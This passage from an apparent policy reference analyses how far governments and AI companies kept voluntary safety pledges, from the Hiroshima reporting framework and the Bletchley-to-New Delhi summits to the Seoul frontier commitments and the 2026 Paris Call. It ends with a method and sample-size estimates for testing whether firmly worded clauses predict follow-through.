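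Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, mostly the people who had written the answers. Many were unsure what some questions meant or how much detail to give. Some had mostly rearranged already public information, while others had to collect information from different departments. Several found that this improved internal coordination. This finding is some of the best evidence that the framework changed anything, but it concerns how companies organise themselves, not how safe their systems are.

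European law may explain some of the apparent follow-through, as it may with the North Sea declarations. Hersey (2025) notes in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that companies emphasised the influence of EU legislation on how they govern AI.

### Can reporting make up for soft wording?

The OECD argues that disclosure in a common format lets outsiders compare companies. Its *G7 AI transparency reporting* describes the reports as a benchmark for responsible AI and a basis for accountability. Customers could choose suppliers with better safeguards, and companies could copy their rivals' practices. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* adds that a voluntary code can be incorporated into private contracts and influence court decisions on liability. A company might then face legal consequences for ignoring the code, even though it is voluntary.

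But this pressure depends on comparison, and the participants don't want to be ranked. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking to a meeting of companies, officials and academics, some objected strongly. The OECD reports that participants feared a ranking could punish honesty and discourage companies from taking part. The worry is reasonable, since a company that admits to failures could rank below one that writes only about its values. Without some judgement of quality, however, a company gets the same listing for an empty report as for a careful one.

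Critics object, more basically, that a company's description of itself is not evidence of what it does. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, point out that nothing guarantees that companies follow such voluntary guidelines. Bogen and colleagues warn that readers may come to see the reports as public relations, and they want companies to say which parts an independent auditor has checked.

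How far the objection holds depends on the action:

| What the code asks for | What a reader can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public reporting on a system's abilities and limits | Whether the company has published such a document | Weaknesses that it knows about but left out |
| Work towards sharing information on incidents | Whether it says that it has a procedure | How many incidents it had, and how many it shared |
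| Ways to identify AI-generated content | Which method it names, and sometimes whether its output carries a mark | How much of its output carries one |

The published document is itself the evidence for the first action, and the questionnaire adds little beyond a link. A report on incidents can show follow-through only if the company gives numbers that someone else can confirm.

The reports were most useful on content labelling. The OECD found that most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but that only larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar tools, and few had adopted them widely. This revealed a gap between the code and what companies did, but nobody could call it a breach, because the code recommends these tools only "where technically feasible" and each company can decide what is feasible for its own products. Reporting can partly make up for a missing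 check, but it doesn't remove the other hedges.

Repeated reports could be more revealing than the first round because readers can compare an organisation's latest answers with its earlier ones. For the 16 organisations that have reported twice, a researcher could look for measures described as plans in 2025 and ask for proof that those measures existed a year later. This will be difficult because many of the first reports don't say which measures were only plans.

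## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Companies that fill in the Hiroshima questionnaire have no final deadline. At the AI summits, governments usually knew roughly when they would next meet, so they could set a deadline for themselves and for companies. They met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026.

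### Ten promises by governments

The first two summits were small and focused on safety. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the EU warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the 2024 summit in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed on a longer text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024).

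The later summits were larger and covered much more than safety. The Paris statement, signed by 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, deals mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy and development. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "safety". In it, 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency mostly "take note" of voluntary schemes.

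The table scores ten clauses from these texts. Most of them concern research, safety institutes or severe risks, so they are not a random sample. No one seems to have published a country-by-country check of whether these promises were kept, so the follow-through ratings are this reference's own.

| Summit | Promise | Points earned | Score | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | "Resolve to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" | Firm verb, no condition, named actor | 3 | Partly done: safety institutes formed a network in 2024, but without China |
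| Bletchley | Cooperate "to identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks | Firm verb, named actor | 2 | Impossible to judge |
| Bletchley | "Look forward to meeting again in 2024" | No condition, definite act, date, named actor | 4 | Done: they met in Seoul in May |
| Seoul, leaders | "Strive to promote cooperation on safety research" | No condition, named actor | 2 | Partly done: institutes have met and tested models together, but their priorities have since moved apart |
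| Seoul, ministers | "Plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate" | Named actor | 1 | Partly done: joint tests involved some sharing, but outsiders can't see how much |
| Seoul, ministers | "Resolve to work together to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk" | No condition, named actor | 2 | Done: full reports came out in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Seoul, ministers | "Plan to collaborate" on severe-risk thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before Paris | No condition, definite result, date, named actor | 4 | Not done: the Paris statement contains no proposals and does not mention thresholds |
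| Paris | "Reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" a UN scientific panel on AI | Firm verb, no condition, definite act, named actor | 4 | Done: the UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 |
| Paris | "Will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" | Firm verb, no condition, named actor | 3 | Impossible to judge |
| New Delhi | "Will work to foster shared understanding", "while respecting national sovereignty" | Named actor | 1 | Impossible to judge |

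The three promises that governments kept score 4, 4 and 2, and the one they clearly dropped also scores 4. There are too few promises here to prove that wording is useless as a predictor, but these results give no sign that the score works.

Three of the ten clauses are too vague to judge. A government could say it had acted "as appropriate" whether it passed a strict law, paid for a little research or did nothing. A single speech about false content online would count as "addressing" risks to information integrity, yet that clause scores 3 because it has a firm verb, no condition and a named actor. A promise that cannot be checked can therefore score higher than one that governments demonstrably kept.

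Some of the kept promises also required very little. When governments said they looked forward to meeting again, South Korea had already agreed to co-host the next summit. Governments had also promised the UN panel in the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 UN agreement, before repeating the promise in Paris.

### Promises with an owner

Each promise that governments kept had a person or organization responsible for it. The most successful promise to come out of Bletchley was a scientific report. The Bletchley Declaration doesn't mention it, so a researcher who scored only the declaration would have missed it. British ministers announced the report separately and told the UK Parliament that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead it. Britain's new AI Safety Institute supplied the staff. Bengio's group published an interim version in time for Seoul and the full report shortly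 before Paris, as the Seoul ministers had hoped.

The report was also easy for most governments to support. Britain paid for the staff, and other countries mainly had to nominate experts. None of them had to change a policy because of its findings.

Paid staff also supported cooperation among safety institutes. Ten countries and the EU endorsed a Seoul Statement of Intent on the science of AI safety, and institutes from several of them held their first network meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Priorities then changed, and Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But both bodies survived, and their staff could keep working with colleagues abroad.

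The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society on proposals for risk thresholds. A threshold is the point at which a model's risks would be severe without further safeguards, for example because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The ministers didn't say who would write the proposals or pay for the work. The governments made this promise jointly, so none of them had to answer for it alone, whereas each country at the Nuclear Security Summits had brought promises of its own.

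The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* is worded more firmly in its title than in its text, which describes the proposals only as an "ambition".

Changes of government may have contributed to the failure. Britain elected a new government about six weeks after Seoul, and President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. But these changes can't fully explain it, because Emmanuel Macron was president of France throughout. His government had joined the Seoul statement, and it hosted the summit where the proposals were due.

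Work on thresholds continued elsewhere. Companies set their own, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the levels of risk that developers would accept. But the code grew out of the EU's AI Act, so it would be wrong to credit the Seoul ministers for it.

This explanation was proposed after the outcomes were known, and it is easy to find an owner for a promise that has been kept. A fair test would record who owned each promise before anyone knew the outcome.

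### What a signature says

Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign at Paris. Signing was a poor measure of commitment to AI safety, since the signatories included Monaco and the Vatican but not the United Kingdom, which had one of the world's largest AI safety institutes.

The two governments also objected for different reasons. British officials said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. US Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. A count of signatures does not distinguish between these refusals, although Britain objected partly to what the text left out.

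A year later, both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Their endorsement is poor evidence that they had become more willing to make commitments, because the declaration calls for almost no government action. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the summit as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments".

Still, the refusals at Paris suggest that signatures carry some meaning. If signing had no consequences, neither government would have had much reason to attract criticism by refusing. Presumably they expected others to treat a signature as support for the statement's general direction. But knowing that a government supports the general direction is little help in predicting whether it will carry out a particular clause.

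The lists are also hard to compare. Six of the 27 countries whose ministers joined the Seoul statement are missing from the Paris list: Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The list alone doesn't show which of them objected to the text. China joined the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but is missing from the Seoul ministers' statement.

Countries can also join late. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit, and the New Delhi list grew from the 88 endorsements that Fortune reported to 92. The later summits had softer wording but were also larger, so either difference could explain why they attracted more signatures.

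### What 16 companies promised at Seoul

Companies made the firmest promise of the summit series. At Seoul, the British and Korean governments announced that 16 developers had agreed to voluntary commitments. The developers included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024).

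Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework explains how the company will measure severe risks, what level of risk it would find intolerable, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. The table lists this promise with five others from the same text.

| Promise | Points earned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit | Firm verb, no condition, definite act, date, named actor | 5 |
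| "Set out thresholds" for intolerable risk | Firm verb, no condition, definite act, named actor | 4 |
| "Explain how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing risks | Firm verb, no condition, definite act, named actor | 4 |
| "Commit not to develop or deploy" a model if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds | Firm verb, no condition, named actor | 3 |
| "Work toward information sharing" | No condition, named actor | 2 |
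| "Should still share" further details with trusted bodies, "as appropriate" | Named actor | 1 |

None of these gets the point for a built-in check. The companies promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, but they do the reporting themselves. They may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

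The promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model, which sounds like the strictest of the six, gets no point for a definite act because each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Outsiders can see that a company has released a model, but they usually can't tell whether the release broke the promise.

The clause on outsiders, by contrast, is firm and easy to check, but a company can keep it by writing that it involves no outsiders.

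### After the deadline

The Midas Project, a watchdog organisation, ran a public tracker of the commitments and graded the companies. After the deadline, the tracker showed that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency.

On the University of Toronto's scale, the companies' six scores of +1, four of 0 and six of −1 average zero, which converts to 50%. The G7's graded AI promises average about 92%. The comparison is rough because the graders and standards differ, but the companies' promise was much harder to keep, because each company had to produce a particular document by a particular day, whereas G7 governments could often get full marks by citing programmes they already had.

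Companies could meet the commitments without meeting them well. The Midas Project (2025) gave its highest grade, a B−, to Anthropic and gave six companies an F. It criticised all the companies' risk thresholds, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, as vague and incomplete. It also found strengths, such as several frameworks' attention to biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The Midas Project could announce its results nine days after the deadline because everyone knew when the frameworks were due. The promise to "work toward information sharing" has no deadline, so it cannot be monitored in the same way.

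Some companies published late. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies that had frameworks by December 2025. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories. The six signatories not listed were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

The count of ten out of 16 overstates what the pledge achieved, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. Of the other 13 signatories, seven had published one by the end of 2025. Some of those seven might have done so without the pledge, since publishing a framework was becoming normal among large developers.

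The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a small comparison between companies that signed at Seoul and companies that did not. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine companies up to June 2026. Five of the seven signatories had published a framework; the other two, Mistral and Z.ai, had not. Neither of the two non-signatories, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had published one.

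Nationality may explain part of this pattern. All five companies with a framework are American, while three of the four without one are Chinese. Binding rules matter too. The institute notes that these five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, and California now requires large developers to publish such documents. As with the North Sea declarations, some apparent compliance with a pledge may be compliance with the law.

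### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Publishing a framework is only the first step, because the other Seoul commitments depend on what it contains. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. They point out that new laws increasingly include the frameworks in reporting requirements, so a company may later be held to account for what it wrote voluntarily.

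The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that the thresholds in the frameworks were rarely numerical. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and xAI has no clear procedure for deciding whether to release a model once it crosses a threshold. A company can therefore keep the dated promise in full even if its framework barely constrains its managers.

Several companies have also weakened the commitments they first published. According to the institute, Anthropic had promised to pause unilaterally if risks became too high, but now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The institute also found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had weakened its own.

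Replacing "will pause" with "will consider pausing if competitors do" lowers a clause's wording score by two points, one for losing the firm verb and one for adding a condition. This is the selection problem occurring over time. The companies changed their wording to match what they were prepared to do, so a researcher who scored only the latest version might find that they kept their word very well.

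But the revisions also suggest that the old wording mattered to the companies. If they had felt free to ignore a promise to pause, they would have had less reason to rewrite it.

It is less clear whether the changes break the Seoul commitments. The text contains no exception for competition, and the companies did commit not to develop or deploy a model in the extreme case. But they may let their approaches "evolve" as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. This provision works more like a formal exit than a hedge, because a company has to use it openly. Nobody can show a breach of the promise itself until a company goes ahead with a model whose risks exceed its own threshold.

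Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, so it is not a neutral observer. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies with open models, whose customers can add their own safeguards. That may be a fair complaint about the overall grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised in 2024.

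### The company pledges at New Delhi

Developers made two more voluntary promises at New Delhi, neither about severe risks. They said they would share anonymised statistics on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and skills, and would improve tests of how well models work in different languages and cultural settings.

The promise about statistics is easier to check, because a company either publishes some or doesn't. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both already released such studies in 2025, so another one would be weak evidence that the pledge had any effect. To grade the promise on testing, someone would have to record which languages each company already tested, then decide how much improvement was enough.

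Neither promise replaces the Seoul commitments, because a company could keep both and still have no plan for a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks.

### Grading companies from what they publish

The most detailed study of company pledges, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examines what 16 AI companies had done to meet an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments. The Biden administration secured these from 15 of the companies in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

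Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. For example, the commitment to let outsiders report weaknesses became two indicators: whether a company offered rewards or prizes for finding them, and whether its existing reward scheme covered AI. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024, rather than news reports or leaks, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

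The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum's members also develop many of the best-known models, so membership may not explain their higher scores.

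The results varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 1 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% | 8 |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | 11 |

Model weights are the numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's controls. Some companies may have protected their weights well without describing how, since the details could help a thief. The 17% score could therefore reflect secrecy as well as weak security. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the low score on rewards, because a company that wants outsiders to report weaknesses has good reason to advertise its rewards.

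The 92% is too high because half of the companies did not make models that produce audio or images, and many of these got full marks for having nothing to label. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any of the commitments.

Vague wording also made grading harder here. Companies had committed "generally" to aims that included protecting children, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Graders who have to invent a standard for a vague promise may choose one that is easy to meet, as with the G7 promise on AI and work.

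Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. They gave points in about 53% of cases, so if each reader started from roughly that rate, chance alone would produce about 50% agreement. Kappa would then be

(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51.

This is only moderate agreement, although the whole group discussed the disagreements before settling the final scores. Wang and colleagues say ambiguous wording was one of the main causes of the disagreements.

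Grading from public evidence can be too harsh, because apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof. Such grading can also be too generous, because a policy on a website doesn't show that staff follow it. The Future of Life Institute tries to fill some gaps with a survey, but it also has to rely largely on what companies disclose. For instance, Anthropic's rating for carrying out its safety framework comes from the company's own answers.

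Whether a pledge appears to have been kept also depends on when it is checked. At Bletchley, four developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given Britain's institute the promised access. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that gave the American institute access to their models. A grader would have recorded mostly failure in April but at least some cooperation in December.

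The White House had said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, but that administration left office in January 2025. The commitments remained, with no one clearly responsible for enforcing them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require each company to report after six months on what it did and what it changed because of the pledge. Without the report on changes, a company that had tested its models for years would get the same credit for testing as one that started because of the pledge.

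## The Paris Call of November 2026 and how to test a wording score

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, too recently for anyone to know whether they will keep it. Researchers can still score its wording and decide what would count as success before they know the outcome.

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing at the Élysée Palace, and about 50 people took part in person or by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society organisations. The companies include Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the talks, but the United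 States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

The official lists of signatories differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The declaration is open to new signatures, which could explain the additions but not the omission. Researchers would have to establish who had signed by a given date before grading anyone.

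### Twenty clauses

The table scores the Dutch version of the text, excluding the preamble. It includes sentences that only "recognize" or "acknowledge" something, because a test of hedging needs the weakest wording too.

| Who | Clause | Points earned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | "Committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating models and managing risks | Firm verb, no condition, definite result, named actor | 4 |
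| All | "Committed to reinforcing technical cooperation" | Firm verb, no condition, named actor | 3 |
| All | "Recognize the role" of existing networks in making tests comparable | No condition, named actor | 2 |
| All | "Agree to publish the non-sensitive findings" of evaluations | Firm verb, definite act, named actor | 3 |
| All | Agree to create a "publicly accessible shared repository" | Firm verb, no condition, definite result, named actor | 4 |
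| All | "Affirm the principle of responsibility and accountability" | No condition, named actor | 2 |
| All | "Commit to ensure strict compliance" with national authorities' safety standards | Firm verb, no condition, named actor, check | 4 |
| Nobody named | "Clear incentives can be used" to encourage safety | No condition | 1 |
| Governments | "Recognize the need" for laws on liability for large-scale damage | No condition, named actor | 2 |
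| Developers | "Commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks" | Firm verb, no condition, definite act, named actor | 4 |
| Developers | Commit to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" | Firm verb, named actor | 2 |
| Developers | "Commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations" | Firm verb, no condition, named actor | 3 |
| Developers | "Acknowledge the risk" of people removing safeguards, "while preserving the benefits" of open models | Named actor | 1 |
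| Developers | "Recognize the importance" of internal risk management and monitoring | No condition, named actor | 2 |
| Developers | "Committed to working on a clear governance structure" | No condition, named actor | 2 |
| All | "Committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" | Firm verb, no condition, named actor | 3 |
| Nobody named | Rapid alert systems are "essential" | No condition | 1 |
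| All | "Recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious incidents | No condition, named actor | 2 |
| All | Recognize the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" | No condition, named actor | 2 |
| Governments | "Commit to offer secure and confidential channels" for whistleblowers | Firm verb, no condition, definite act, named actor | 4 |

The average score is 2.55. Half of the clauses have a firm verb, but none has a date, and only the one on safety standards has a built-in check. That clause depends on national authorities, which must first set or recognise the standards and then oversee compliance.

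Some of these scores are debatable. "Non-sensitive" counts as a condition because the signatories decide which findings are sensitive. The shutdown clause gets no point for a definite act because its examples include "restrictions" as well as pauses and shutdowns, so a company might keep the promise just by limiting what a model can do.

The wording on incidents is weaker than news reports suggest. Josh Scott (2026) wrote that companies had committed to providing early warnings, in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories commit to early warning systems in general, but only recognise the "value" of telling one another about serious incidents.

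### The case for the text, and CeSIA's objection

Macron said participants had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The signatories argue in the declaration that no government, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. They also want common technical standards and evaluation methods, so that countries can compare results. If countries adopt these, a later agreement could use the shared methods to set limits on risk.

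Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Paris Call lacks means of enforcement. The report also notes the lack of shared risk limits. CeSIA predicted in an earlier post, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, that voluntary principles would be abandoned, bypassed or ignored. It wanted an international agency, modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to help set common red lines and verify that countries and companies respect them.

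This text has no dates or checks, which supports CeSIA's criticism of it. But CeSIA's prediction about voluntary principles is too sweeping, since most of the companies that promised a safety framework at Seoul eventually published one.

### How "where appropriate" works

The clause on outside testing contains several hedges. Developers commit to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

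Suppose a developer releases four models and lets outsiders test one. If it had promised outside testing for every model, it would have kept its promise for 25% of them. Under the Paris Call, it can say that testing was appropriate only for that one model, and so claim a rate of 100%. If outsiders test none of the four, it can say that testing was never appropriate, and there is no percentage to calculate.

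To prove a breach, a critic would have to show that testing was appropriate. The declaration sets no standard for when testing is appropriate and leaves that decision to the developer alone. The words "consistent with existing practices" also let a developer argue that it need not do anything new.

A developer can have good reasons not to involve outsiders, for example when it makes a small update to a model that outsiders have already tested. But negotiators could explicitly exempt minor updates, or require developers to publish their reasons whenever they skip a test. Outsiders could check compliance with either rule.

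### Success criteria for three clauses

The following criteria apply to the year ending on 9 November 2027. Graders would assess outside testing and shutdown mechanisms separately for each developer, and incident alerts for the signatories as a group. A "major model" is one that its developer presents as its most capable so far.

| Subject | Done | Partly done | Not done | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
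| Outside testing | Independent evaluators tested every new major model, and they or the developer published the main findings | They tested only some models, or nobody published the findings | They tested none | Developers' safety reports and evaluators' own reports |
| Incident alerts | Signatories published a common classification of incidents, and both companies and governments used a shared alert channel | They did one of these | They only held meetings or made statements | The classification, the channel's rules, and counts of alerts from senders and recipients |
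| Shutdown mechanisms | The developer described a mechanism covering training, internal use and public use, and an outside body confirmed that it worked in a drill | It described a mechanism, but without outside confirmation or full coverage | It published no description, or the mechanism failed when needed | Safety frameworks, evaluators' statements and incident reports |

If no serious incident occurs during the year, a test alert would count as using the channel. A developer that releases no major model would get no grade for outside testing.

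The declaration doesn't specify which signatories are "developers of frontier models". Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models, and Synthesia makes AI videos, so either could say that the promises for frontier developers don't apply to it. Graders should publish a list of the signatories they count as developers before they look at any results.

The criteria for shutdown mechanisms are stricter than the promise, because developers did not promise to publish a description or let anyone observe a drill. A company that discloses nothing might still have an excellent mechanism. Researchers could count nondisclosure as "not done" in the main analysis, then repeat the analysis without those companies. If the result changed, the main result would depend more on disclosure than on safety.

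These three clauses score 2, 2 and 3, which is too narrow a range to test whether higher scores predict better follow-through. A more interesting comparison is between two of the clauses that score 4, on whistleblower channels and the repository. Each government can set up whistleblower channels by itself, whereas the signatories have to create the repository together, and the declaration names nobody to run or pay for it. If ownership matters as much as the earlier summits suggest, the whistleblower channels should have better follow-through despite the equal wording scores.

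That comparison needs a baseline too. France, Finland and the Netherlands already had whistleblower laws under a 2019 EU directive, so graders would need to know whether, before the governments signed, those laws covered people who report systemic risks from AI.

### A test across many pledges

One declaration can't show whether wording predicts behaviour. For a proper test, researchers would start with a fixed list of texts, split them all into clauses, and grade either every clause or a random sample. They would not replace clauses that are hard to grade, because that would remove many of the hedged ones.

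Clauses that nobody can judge should also stay in the results. Suppose graders assess 50 firm clauses and 50 hedged ones. Signatories kept 27 of the firm clauses and broke 18, and the other five are impossible to judge. They kept 21 of the hedged clauses and broke nine, and the other 20 are impossible to judge. If researchers drop the unclear cases, signatories kept 70% of the hedged clauses and 60% of the firm ones. Counting all 100 clauses reverses the order, to 42% of the hedged clauses and 54% of the firm ones, so researchers should publish both comparisons.

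The people who score the wording should not know what happened afterwards. The easiest way to ensure this is to score each text soon after governments adopt it, as with the Paris Call here. For older texts, researchers would need scorers who had not followed the subject. A language model may be unsuitable for this, even if it scores clauses well, because its training data could include news about the outcomes.

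The graders should see a neutral question, such as "Did independent evaluators test the developer's new models?", instead of the clause. The evidence they see shouldn't quote the promise either. After grading, they could guess whether each promise was firm or hedged. If they guessed much better than chance, they probably recognised some of the promises.

Before grading begins, researchers would also record what each signatory was already doing, so they could report change as well as follow-through. Suppose outsiders tested 50% of the signatories' new models in the year before the Paris Call and 70% in the year after it, while the share at companies that did not sign rose from 40% to 55%. The signatories' share rose by 20 points, only five more than the share at the other companies.

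The pledge might not have caused even those five points, and Google and Meta would be a poor comparison group by themselves. Google has also made other promises. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible AI development, less than a month after the Paris Call.

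Finally, researchers should compare firm and hedged clauses that cover the same subject and are similarly difficult to carry out. The Paris Call has a firm clause on disclosing a model's risks and a hedged one on outside evaluation, both addressed to the same developers, but publishing a document is easier than giving outsiders access to a model. Experts could rate the difficulty of each task from the neutral questions, and researchers could then use those ratings to match the clauses. This would reduce the selection problem but not remove it, because negotiators may know about obstacles that the experts don't.

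### How many clauses would be enough?

A common rule of thumb for comparing the averages of two groups is

n ≈ 16(σ/δ)²

where n is the number of clauses in each group, σ is the spread (standard deviation) of compliance between clauses, and δ is the gap that researchers hope to detect. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7. It corresponds to a two-sided test at the usual 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists.

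A reasonable starting point for δ is the 12-point gap between strong and weak verbs in the G20 data. The G20's climate commitments imply a spread of about 21 points, so 20 is a fair round figure for σ. The sum is then

16 × (20/12)² ≈ 44.4,

or 45 clauses in each group after rounding up. Using the unrounded gap of 12.33 points gives about 42. Researchers would therefore need some 84 to 90 clauses in total.

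The University of Toronto has graded nine of the G7's AI promises, four with a firm verb and five without. With groups that small, the same formula puts the smallest detectable gap at about 38 points, so a real 12-point advantage for firm wording could easily go unnoticed.

The estimate of 45 assumes that the groups are the same size and have the same spread, that every clause is independent, and that scorers put every clause in the right group. It also assumes that each clause has an average grade across many signatories, as in the G20 data. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

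| Assumption | Clauses needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Spread of 20 points, gap of 12 | 45 |
| Scorers put 10% of the clauses in each group in the wrong one | 70 |
| Each text supplies ten clauses, with a correlation of 0.1 between their results | 85 |
| The real gap is 6 points | 178 |
| Each clause is simply kept or broken, and signatories keep about 75% | 209 |

Scoring errors put some firm clauses in the hedged group and some hedged clauses in the firm group. If 10% of each group is misplaced, a 12-point gap between the groups shrinks to 9.6 points, which is harder to detect. Good agreement between readers would mean fewer such errors, so detecting the gap would take much less grading.

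Clauses from the same text share signatories, political circumstances and often a monitor, so 20 clauses from the Paris Call provide less evidence than 20 from separate agreements. The figure of 85 is for a study in which some texts supply only firm clauses and others only hedged ones. Comparing firm and hedged clauses within each text would require a smaller sample, because the shared factors would affect both groups.

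Governments have made enough AI promises for a study of this size. G7 leaders alone made 105 between 2018 and 2025, though many overlap. The grading would take more work, because 90 clauses with ten signatories each would require 900 grades, or 1,800 if two people graded everything independently.
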